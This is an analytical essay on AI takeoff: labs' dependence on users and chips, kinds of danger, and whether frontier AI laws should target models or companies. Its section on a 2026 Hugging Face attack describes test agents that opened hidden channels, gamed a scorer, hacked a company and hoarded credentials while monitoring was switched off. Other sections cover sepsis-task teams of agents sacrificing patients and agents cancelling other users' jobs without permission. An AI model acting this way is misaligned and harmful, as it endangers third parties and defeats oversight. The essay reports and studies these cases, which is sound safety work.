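The wider economy may supply problems to learn from, as well as chips and money. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that a lab cut off from users would mostly get better at its own tests. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

Reed starts from the claim that AI models become good at what they practise. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments. Mechanize says each environment takes about a week's work by an engineer who has found a particular failure in a frontier model. If skill spread easily from one task to another, labs would have less need for environments built around particular failures.

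For most jobs, Reed continues, labs have nothing suitable for a model to practise on, so learning more efficiently from each example doesn't help. Programmers have put an enormous amount of their actual work online as code, but text about running a company or negotiating a deal mostly describes the work from outside. The board game Dominion is a small example. There is plenty of strategy advice online, and Claude can write convincingly about the game, but Reed says Claude does not play it very well.

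A lab could try to simulate the missing experience, but it would have to know whether its simulation was realistic. This is difficult even in programming, where Reed points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Business has a further problem, which he traces to Hayek. Customers reveal what they want by choosing between real products, so some of the information does not exist until somebody offers them a product.

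Mathematics and coding are the obvious test cases because a computer can check many of the results. For example, it can test immediately whether a model's program runs, before any customer tries it. Chan and colleagues partly attribute recent progress in both fields to this kind of fast feedback.

Reed already makes an exception for coding, and the same reasoning covers mathematics, so these successes don't refute him. They matter more for AI research, which also falls largely within his exception because agents can test changes to a training program without leaving the data centre. A lab without users could therefore have a rapid takeoff in AI research ability, while its models improved much less at running a business or treating patients.

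Ord reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He argues that even unlimited computing power might not make current kinds of AI good at tasks whose results no program can score. He adds that existing training data contain little of the knowledge that people find hard to put into words.

It is less clear how long this would hold a lab back. Reed admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess, and most of his evidence about how poorly skills transfer is anecdotal. An AI that learned quickly on the job might catch up soon after its release. Reed replies that isolated researchers could not tell which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems. But a large company would have some real problems of its own, in its contracts, accounts and computer failures. His argument gives better reason to expect a delay than to think an isolated lab could never produce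 a generally capable AI.

Labs are not isolated from the wider economy at present. A lab could keep its newest model for research and learn from customers who use an older one. It would see which problems customers bring and which answers they reject, although the newer model would no longer make some of the older model's mistakes.

### Supply chains and governments

Labs have less freedom with physical inputs. Most frontier labs are American, and most AI computing power is in the United States. But Davidson and colleagues point out that better chips would also depend on semiconductor industries in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A lab could not replace these suppliers quickly, because a new chip factory takes years to build.

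If memory chips ran short, a lab could try to do more with the ones it had. A software improvement that halved the memory each model needed would have the same effect as doubling the supply, and a lab could introduce it much sooner than anyone could build a new chip factory.

Building data centres and chip factories also requires political consent. Davidson and colleagues think that countries such as China and Saudi Arabia would be more likely to play a large part if growth came to depend on producing many more chips. These countries are willing and able to expand industry quickly, thanks to a strong industrial base and permissive regulation.

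Stricter countries could therefore slow this kind of growth at home, or lose it to others. But blocking new data centres would not stop a lab from improving the software in existing ones.

### Is electricity part of what grows?

Something isn't part of takeoff just because a lab depends on it. A lab can't run experiments without electricity, and it also needs a water supply and a road to the data centre. If all of these counted, every takeoff would belong to the whole economy by definition, and we would learn nothing about how growth works from saying so.

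An input should count as part of the takeoff if AI's progress increases its supply soon enough to affect the next rounds of improvement. Suppose a lab has a fixed supply of 500 megawatts for several months, and during that time its software becomes twice as efficient. The lab can then do twice as much research with the same power. The research depends on the power station, but the station produces no more electricity than before, so electricity is an outside input over those months.

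Now suppose the better AI earns enough money to build a second power station, which supplies a second data centre full of AI researchers. Electricity is now part of the loop, because progress in AI has increased the supply, which produces further progress. Building the station and data centre takes years, so an input can be outside the loop over six months but part of it over ten years.

Chips enter the loop sooner than power stations because a manufacturer can make a better design in an existing factory. Users can enter even sooner, since a lab that releases a model may learn about its failures within weeks and use them to train the next version. For skills that a lab cannot test itself, users may therefore be part of the loop even when the lab's electricity suppliers are not.

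A company can control a lab's growth without growing itself. For example, an electricity company whose output had been flat for decades could stop a lab's growth in a minute by cutting off its power.

### How long could a lab manage alone?

A lab's progress currently depends heavily on new computing power. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill report that the computing power used to train frontier models has been growing about 4.2-fold a year, while better algorithms have made it about three times as effective each year. Measured in doublings, more than half of the combined growth comes from computing power. A lab that could use only its existing chips would lose that growth, and would also lose some of the growth from algorithms if it needed more chips for experiments.

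Full automation of research could change this. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that the first AI systems able to do all of AI development might create dramatically more advanced systems within months, even with fixed computing power. In the forecast by Chan and colleagues, the pace of AI progress increases tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. If the world's stock of AI chips kept doubling every year, it would grow by only about 7% in that time. New chips would then contribute little, and it would be reasonable to treat the lab as self-contained.

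That forecast assumes that the returns to research stay at their estimated level and that nothing else runs short. A lab with fully automated research would, on a cautious estimate, be self-contained for three months to a year. That range runs from roughly the time it takes to train one new model to roughly the time it takes the stock of chips to double. The lab would still need enough money to pay its suppliers, and they would need to honour their contracts. The period would be shorter if experiments needed many more chips, or if the lab wanted skills that its models could learn only from users.

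Growth might eventually depend on slower industries. In one scenario that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill find plausible, a rapid software explosion slows down after about a thousandfold improvement, roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Further acceleration can't come until there are better chips and new factories. In that case, the lab would take off in the first year or two, and the industrial economy would follow later.

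## How do the dangers differ with the entity chosen?

Each entity poses a different kind of danger. An AI could have the wrong aims, a lab's owners could misuse an obedient AI, a research process could run without anyone fully checking it, and an economy could squeeze people out. These dangers may also arrive at different times if a lab takes off first and heavy industry follows years later.

| Entity | Who or what acts | How harm comes about | An early sign | Why people watching elsewhere could miss it |
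|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | AI agents | They pursue unintended aims or leave their intended environment | Cheating becomes more common during training | Good results can hide how the agents got them |
| Lab | A few people who control the best AI | They use it to gain power over others | A small group uses the strongest model with less logging than other staff | The model follows instructions and passes its tests |
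| Research pipeline | Many agents and people, each with a small part | Errors get through because nobody checks the whole | People catch fewer errors that someone has planted as a test | Every part passes its own check |
| Wider system | Competing companies and governments | Competition gradually removes people from decisions | Organisations that keep people in charge lose ground | Each company is profitable and obeys the law |

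### Who attacked Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These counts come from an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which Greenblatt (2026) summarises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

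Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce an answer to any task without solving it. But they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to find the answers to the test, as METR and Redwood told Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's version of the scorer did not actually check how an agent had reached an answer, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

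One way to explain the attack is to blame the model. A single internal research model was behind most of the activity, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, accounted for roughly 5%. We can't infer much about Sol's own tendencies from that share without knowing how many Sol agents were running. Better evidence comes from training. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents both became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that the training had rewarded the cheating. The agents also rarely gave up. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

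But copies of the same model behaved very differently. Some agents read the messages, concluded that the attack was unethical and left. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then did so when a second agent posted its approval with a six-minute deadline. Agents divided up the work, and some ended their own runs early to gather information for the others. OpenAI's security team unintentionally erased the messages when it rebuilt the affected system in early July, but agents had a new channel running by 8 July. The group therefore had abilities and a persistence that no single agent had.

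OpenAI's own procedures also failed. It ran the tests with fewer safeguards than it uses for customers, and without the monitoring of agents' written reasoning that it used on many training runs. One team had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a security incident on 5 July did not realise how significant the messages were. Forlini reports that OpenAI learned of the breach only about a week after it happened. METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine the safeguards, so this part of the story relies on OpenAI's account. The company has little reason to invent failures, but it has more reason to claim, as it does, that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team over a day before the breach.

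The attack is best described as the work of a group of agents. Nobody ordered it, and no single agent ran it from beginning to end. The model's training explains why so many copies were ready to cheat. But the company matters most for prevention, because it chose the training, the tasks and the safeguards.

The incident is limited evidence about takeoff. OpenAI had given the agents tasks that may have been impossible, and they were aiming for a good score rather than lasting power. Greenblatt notes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. However, OpenAI also found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group later. If agents like these were building a lab's next model instead of taking a test, they could also influence its aims. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep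 running outside their operators' computers, in networks that would be hard to contain.

Someone who followed only OpenAI's products, finances or market share would have had no warning of the attack, because the company never intended to release the model behind most of it.

### A few people with the best AI

A lab could be dangerous even if its models did exactly what they were told. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy.

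Their argument starts from the fact that seizing power has always taken the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government working, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. This is a good reading of history, although some coups have succeeded largely because most people stayed passive.

The next premise is that AI could replace the people who might refuse. This is more plausible for planning, hacking and administration than for physical force, which would require large numbers of robots or automated weapons. A lab that had taken off through software alone would not own those, so it would have to persuade, hire or hack someone who did. The premise becomes more plausible as governments automate. Chan and colleagues point out that automating key state functions could let someone seize or consolidate power with the consent of fewer people.

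Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar then argue that this AI workforce could be loyal to very few people. A head of state or a chief executive could openly deploy AI that put his orders above the law. Someone with access to the training process could also build in a loyalty secretly, and a model that helped to train its successors might pass it on. A lab can retrain any model whose weights it owns, so a model's refusal to help with a coup is only as reliable as the rules about who may change the model.

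Takeoff matters most to the last premise, that a few people could have exclusive access to abilities such as designing weapons or breaking into military networks. The leading labs' public models are similar in ability, which is evidence against a decisive lead. But the people who would have to resist a coup work in courts, armies and government departments, and many of them may have to wait for a model's release. If progress were ten times faster, even a seven-week wait, like the one between METR's test of Claude Mythos 5.2 and Anthropic's announcement, would equal more than a year of progress at today's pace.

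An AI capable of overthrowing a government might keep the power for itself, in which case the real danger would be the model. Lab leaders who attempted a coup would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over, because they would have to trust it with a great deal of power and hide what it was doing from colleagues who might have noticed something wrong. If the AI were obedient, though, the coup would succeed and the leaders would keep the power, so they would be a danger too. Better methods for making AI follow instructions would reduce the danger from the model but increase the danger from whoever gives the instructions.

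Wider access to AI is a more promising defence. Chan and colleagues think the spread of the technology could help preserve checks on power, especially where better AI favours the defender. But it would have to spread quickly enough to matter, and a visible lead may itself be destabilising, since rival states might threaten or attack first.

An outside evaluator who tested only the model could miss this danger, because the model's behaviour might be faultless. The evaluator would also need to know who could use the model, whether anyone else could read the records of their requests, and who could change its training.

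### When nobody checks the whole

An automated research pipeline could do harm without a misaligned model or an ambitious executive. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose the opportunity and expertise to find and fix problems. For example, an engineer who always asks an agent to repair crashing training jobs gets less practice at diagnosing crashes. After a few years, she may be unable to tell a sound repair from one that merely looks sound. Chan and colleagues do not measure how quickly such skills decline. A lab could measure this by periodically planting known errors in its agents' work and recording how many its staff caught.

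Agents can also fail to check each other. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of one manager agent and eight coding agents. The manager divided the job into eight parts, one for each coder. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five Claude models.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had instructions to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. They could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching 27 of them would bring the average cost across all 100 to at least $1,445. A program that met the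 cost target could treat at most 14 patients, so it would miss at least half of the cases.

The teams of agents sacrificed more patients to save money than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

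Greater capability did not consistently make teams worse. In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A lab could not have predicted either result by testing the model alone, and the result of one team task poorly predicted the other.

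Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem when they did. Averaged over the five models, the single agent's safety score was 24 points higher than the team's, but the difference fell to about 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This is only a statistical association, and it relies on another Claude model's reading of the agents' records. The explanation worked much less well for the news task, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

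Each coder behaved reasonably in isolation. Developers train agents to stay within their assigned task, and an agent that rewrote other people's code whenever it saw fit would cause problems of its own. But no coder was assigned to keep the whole program safe.

The experiment suggests that better management can fix part of this problem. Results improved most reliably when the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one coder in charge of meeting them, with authority to change any file. Several other sensible measures did not reliably help, including having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. On the news task with Opus 4.6, even the best combination closed only part of the gap. A lab has to find out which remedy works for its own pipeline, and for that it needs people who can still recognise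 a bad result.

### The same model in different organisations

The sepsis task is a small example of a safe model inside a dangerous organisation. Mythos Preview usually put patients ahead of the budget when it worked alone, but did so less often when nine agents with the same weights shared the work. If a lab planned to use the team but tested only a single agent, it would have approved the wrong system.

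The Hugging Face incident provides evidence for the reverse case, in which a careful organisation contains an unsafe model. After the attack, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model would break into the surrounding computer systems while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. OpenAI also ran its automatic review system on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. With these safeguards, the model would have had the same weights and tendencies from training but far fewer chances to do damage.

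A hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a lab that runs many agents. Suppose one agent in ten would attempt a break-in without the protections and one in a thousand with them. Among 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic was running at once in August 2026, 30 would still try. The protections also have to cover internal work, where OpenAI had left them off. Organisational safeguards are therefore strong but fragile, since one team can undo them by skipping them for a single test.

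### Competition without a culprit

The wider economy might harm people even if no model or company set out to do so. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same outcome whoever takes part. Its example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people can lead at different times, and the group still arrives. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to persuade one member to leave it.

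Critch then imagines a "production web" of companies. Software begins to manage staff better than managers do, and companies that do not adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other, because they negotiate faster, and eventually they can operate without outside input. They sell people excellent goods at low prices, so nobody can show a court that they have done harm. By the time people realise that the companies are not acting in humanity's long-term interest, society depends on them too much to stop them. The companies then exhaust resources that people need and machines do not, such as drinking water.

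Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves to keep up. In the last version, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract business, and stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. Every version ends the same way because competition rewards whoever produces faster. Critch compares competition to a control loop, like a thermostat, that corrects departures from its course, and does not regard it as an agent with a will of its own. Shutting down one company would not change that course if another took over its role. He therefore recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as making each AI system safe.

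The obvious objection to Critch's story is that companies have owners. A company with properly aligned AI could automate everything, trade in the production web and still use its profits as its shareholders wished, and no shareholder wants to run out of drinking water. In an online comment on Critch's idea, tkgilbert replies that the structure of a market, including its monopolies, regulation and unions, can explain such outcomes better than the choices of particular firms. That is a good reason to study markets, but it only partly answers the objection, because aligned AI would warn shareholders about the water and they could ask for regulation. Critch's story is most convincing if regulation fails, or if the companies' AI is misaligned to begin with. He assumes the latter, since the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of numbers that earlier training tuned for productivity.

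*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that depends less on misaligned AI. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI could replace people in most of these roles, institutions would have less reason to look after them, even if no AI ever disobeyed an instruction. These effects could reinforce each other. For example, companies with few workers could use their wealth to influence laws, which could make people even less necessary.

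States that live on oil revenue illustrate the idea, because some of them depend little on taxes and give their citizens little say. The main objection is that people can protect themselves with institutions they already have. Norway, for example, earned huge sums from oil and remained a democracy. People could likewise keep their votes and their shares in companies, and ask AI for advice on defending both. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that votes and property rights work only as long as powerful institutions respect them, and that those institutions would be under pressure to stop. Timing also seems important, because Norway had a well-established democracy before it found oil, whereas a rapid takeoff might leave countries little time to prepare.

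Experiments can test a small part of this reasoning, namely whether agents that each serve their own user can leave the whole group worse off. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this with groups of users who shared something, such as a research budget or a clinic's calendar. In some runs, each user had a separate agent, and in others one coordinating agent served everybody. The experiments used 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models.

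Separate agents generally did worse than a single coordinator. When researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other completed work worth 30% of the best possible total, compared with 64% for a single coordinator. Teams that couldn't send messages reached 7%. Larger teams also left a larger share of their members idle. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four did something during the run, but only 10% of those in teams of sixteen did. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission, about four to seven times per run. Those runs usually scored higher than comparable runs without this interference, so a better result for the group could leave some users worse off.

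These results support Critch's view that the arrangement of agents can matter as much as the agents themselves, but they give less support to the idea that a bad outcome will persist whatever anyone does. In the clinic, urgent patients needed appointments that belonged to others, and the agents succeeded if they booked the urgent patient in time and found the displaced patient another slot. Clearer instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. In another setting, agents placed group orders or bookings, often before reading a message about what one member wanted. When the researchers reran failed cases with Opus 5, the agents respected that member's request 46% of the time under the original rules and 73% under a rule that made them read their messages first. Paliskara and colleagues could impose such rules because they designed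 the settings. No one has that authority over the world economy, and companies that profit from the existing rules would resist a change.

A strong central authority could limit how far competitors hand their decisions to machines, but it would make the danger from the lab worse, because whoever controlled it would have the exclusive access to AI that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. Giving many companies and governments equally capable AI would make a coup harder, but it would also leave more competitors under pressure to hand over their decisions.

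## Should rules attach to models or to companies?

Tests of a single agent would have missed the sepsis teams' failures, and the attack on Hugging Face succeeded partly because OpenAI had left safeguards off. How a company uses its models can therefore matter as much as the models themselves. But the main laws on frontier AI start from the model, because lawmakers wanted to regulate a few very capable systems without burdening everyone else.

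An AI law needs a regulatory trigger, which is the property of a model, company or activity that brings it under the law. It also needs duties, which can apply to something other than what met the trigger. For example, a law could cover any company with a very large model and regulate everything the company does, or it could cover large companies but regulate only their largest models.

### Counting operations

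The usual trigger for rules on models is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) used this trigger in 2024. The bill would have required developers of "covered models" to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of more than $500 million.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) traces how the definition of a covered model changed in a California AI bill. In May 2024, the definition included any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 10^26 model from that year. The second criterion was meant to catch capable models that needed less computing power. The final version dropped it and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, to avoid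 burdening cheaper models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that any framework for regulating AI has to keep pace with the technology, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and it is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its benchmark results, training data and number of users.

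Training compute has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training starts, a regulator can verify it, and it tends to rise with capability. But it is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Maldonado notes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the threshold of 10^26 operations comes from a 2023 executive order by President Biden, when no model on the market had crossed it. Grok 3 was the first to cross it, in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Better training methods also let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold can cover ordinary models while missing some dangerous ones.

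### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a property of the developer should trigger regulation. Their main evidence comes from the weeks around the SB 1047 veto, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's training-compute threshold. Reasoning models also do better when they have longer to think about a question, and training compute doesn't include that thinking time. Dozens of small models working together could be as dangerous as one large model, even though each would be under the threshold.

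A law could use dangerous capabilities directly as its trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts disagree about which capabilities matter and how to measure them, and that some may appear partway through training. Such a law would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would bring them under the law.

Other risks come from the lab itself or from a combination of models, rather than from any single model. A lab might guard an important algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. An employee might sabotage the systems that keep the lab safe, or executives might quietly abolish an internal check on their decisions. A highly capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons can also become dangerous when combined with a weaker model that knows about them.

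Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drugs with banking. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker rarely does anything that makes it more dangerous, so American regulators approve drugs one at a time. A bank's mistakes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. The banking comparison suits models that a lab runs on computers it controls and keeps changing. Open-weight models are more like drugs in this respect, because the developer cannot take back or repair the copies that other people have downloaded.

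For example, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators can follow a handful of companies' budgets more easily than changes in training methods. A Michigan bill took a similar approach with lower thresholds. According to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, it would have covered developers that spent at least $100 million in a year, provided that at least $5 million had gone into one model.

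### Mixed laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines the two approaches. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks that covers their internal governance and their own use of their models. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use, by default every three months.

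Nearly all of these duties concern the developer's "frontier models", those above 10^26 operations, even though they look like company regulation. For example, the plan has to explain how the company protects unreleased weights, but the law does not mention algorithmic secrets, one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's main worries. An earlier draft covered some models below that threshold and let the attorney general adjust who counted as a developer. Lawmakers removed both provisions after opponents objected, the California State Assembly reports. Instead, a state department has to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

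New York's RAISE Act takes effect the same day. Its first version also covered models distilled from larger ones, but amendments in March 2026 replaced its definitions with California's. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the state opened its registration site on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

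An Illinois law with the same threshold takes effect in 2027. These state laws may not last in their present form, since a bipartisan draft in Congress proposed to override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The EU rules are tied more closely to the model. Their duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the Commission power to fine developers from August 2026. The Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold without new legislation, whereas California's department can only recommend changes.

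Revenue is an awkward way to pick out frontier companies. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, points out that Airbnb extensively uses Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training as well as in later fine-tuning, so if the base model were large enough, Airbnb might become a large frontier developer by adapting it for customer service. A new lab with $2 billion from investors and no sales would escape the stricter duties. A lab that kept its best models for research, as one would expect a company trying to take off to do, might escape them too. A trigger based on research spending would treat all three more sensibly.

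### A cheaper successor

Ball and Ramakrishnan's hardest example for model-based rules is a model that helps design its replacement. Suppose a lab trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $150 million. The model discovers a design that needs a tenth of the computing power, and the lab uses that design to train an equally capable successor from scratch. The successor finds another tenfold saving, which leads to a third model.

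| Rule | Second model (2 × 10^25 operations) | Third model (2 × 10^24 operations) |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, May 2024 version | Covered if the lab could expect it to match a 10^26 model from 2024 | Covered on the same condition |
| SB 1047, final version | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Covered only on evidence of its capabilities or by a Commission decision |
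| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Not a frontier model, though the lab is still a frontier developer | The same |
| $1 billion in research spending | Covered as part of the lab's work | The same |

Under SB 53, the lab would still have to manage the risks of using the first model for research. Once the second model took over that work, the duty would lapse, although the research would be at least as automated as before. The law firm Nelson Mullins, in its *California SB 53 expanded compliance guide for frontier AI developers*, reads the law to mean that a developer keeps its duties for a model that has crossed the law's computing threshold, even if later computing use drops, but this reading does not extend those duties to a different model that never crossed it.

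In practice, labs often use the compute they save for larger training runs, which would keep their best models above California's threshold. But in a fast software takeoff on a fixed stock of chips, each run would have less time. If a lab's chips can perform 2 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, they can perform only 2 × 10^25 in ten. A lab that trained a new model from scratch every ten days would therefore stay below the threshold. The faster the takeoff, the less likely its models would be to reach it.

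Lawmakers could try to fix the trigger by covering every model that a covered model helped develop. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask how a regulator would then weigh the contributions of people, covered models and smaller models to a single discovery. AI already has some part in more than 90% of Anthropic's research and development, so the rule would cover almost everything the company builds. Programmers elsewhere use the same models, so the rule could also apply to many small companies.

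With a company trigger, this family tree doesn't matter, because all three models belong to the same lab. That is a strong reason to prefer a company trigger for takeoff, when one owner may go through many models quickly. But the duties have to cover all of the lab's models and research, because covering only models above a certain size would bring back the gap in SB 53.

### When does an update make a new model?

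Under the definition used here, any change to the weights produces a different model, but a law that used it would require new paperwork after every small adjustment. A looser definition could let a lab make a model far more capable through a series of minor updates without new paperwork. SB 1047 set numerical thresholds, under which fine-tuning a covered model created another covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

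SB 53 requires a public report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. Large developers decide for themselves what counts as substantial, though they must explain how in plans the public can read. The report is due only when outsiders get access, so a model used only inside the lab never needs one. The rule would be even harder to apply to an AI that learned continually, because there would be no obvious point at which the old model ended and a new one began.

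Ball and Ramakrishnan would rely mainly on regular reports, in which a large developer would describe major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or using. Between reports, the developer would disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk, whether or not it called the result a new model.

This removes an artificial question but leaves some of the difficulty. If progress were ten times faster than today, three months would bring as much of it as two and a half years do now. The reports made between the regular ones would then matter most, and "major decision" is about as vague as "substantially modified". Still, it is better to argue about what counts as a major decision, because that concerns how much more dangerous the lab's AI has become.

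### Splitting up a lab

The obvious way to evade a spending trigger is to divide the research among several companies and keep each below the limit. Triggers based on computing power are open to similar evasion. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of workshops on frontier regulation, compare these triggers to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large payments into smaller ones.

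Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has dealt with this before. Courts can "pierce the veil" of a company that is separate from its owners only on paper, and in bankruptcy they can pool the assets and debts of related companies. Labour law can treat closely linked employers as one, and banking law takes account of who controls whom. A sham division would also be easy to spot because so few companies work at the frontier.

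The economics of the firm strengthens this reply. If a lab keeps control of the separate companies, a common-control test counts them as one. If it gives up control, it loses the right to decide how their models and methods are used where contracts are silent. It also risks leaks, and the companies could demand better terms once it depends on them. Size also makes evasion harder. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in one quarter on short-term computing power alone. If that rate continued and only 25% of the spending went to research, the lab would need at least five companies to keep each one's share within $1 billion a year.

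The harder cases are honest ones, in which the boundary of the firm is unclear.

SB 53 counts companies as affiliates if one controls the other or the same owner controls both. Meta's non-voting stake in Scale AI therefore probably would not make Scale its affiliate, although the stake worried Scale's other customers. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a privately held developer to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, but a listed developer has to name only owners of 50% or more. A listed lab would not have to name a cloud supplier that held a large minority stake in it.

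Joint ventures need their own rule, because two independent companies can build a model that neither could build alone. The New York law defines a "person" to include joint ventures and groups acting in concert. Under that wording, a regulator could treat two companies as a single developer if they trained a model together, as Cursor and SpaceX did before their merger. SB 53's own definitions include no such clause.

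A spending threshold also has to specify whether a lab's payments to contractors count. Suppose a lab spends $700 million on its own research and pays a contractor $400 million for more. If the law counts only in-house work, the lab stays under the $1 billion threshold by outsourcing. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording refers to money spent on research wherever it takes place, so it would probably count both sums. The contractor could still fall below the threshold while holding some of the lab's most valuable secrets, so the lab's duties would have to include supervising such suppliers.

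Rented computing power can distort the count too. Two labs might have identical chips and no other large research costs. One rents its chips for $1.1 billion a year and is covered every year. The other buys them for $4 billion. If the law counts cash, the second lab is covered only for the year of the purchase and the year after. If the law spreads the cost evenly over five years, the figure is $800 million a year and the lab is never covered. Like Coase's tax on sales between companies, a careless definition could change what labs buy and what they own. A limit on training operations avoids this problem because it treats rented and owned chips alike.

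AI agents could make it much cheaper to set up and run separate companies. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib on CLS Blue Sky Blog, proposes companies that people own and AI agents run. Agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear, so it may be hard to tell which one caused a harm, whereas a registered company has a name and assets that a court can seize. This is another argument for regulating companies. But a lab that could create hundreds of these companies in an afternoon could easily scatter its research among them. The proposal requires each company to disclose who owns it, and a regulator would need that information to add up spending across a lab's companies.

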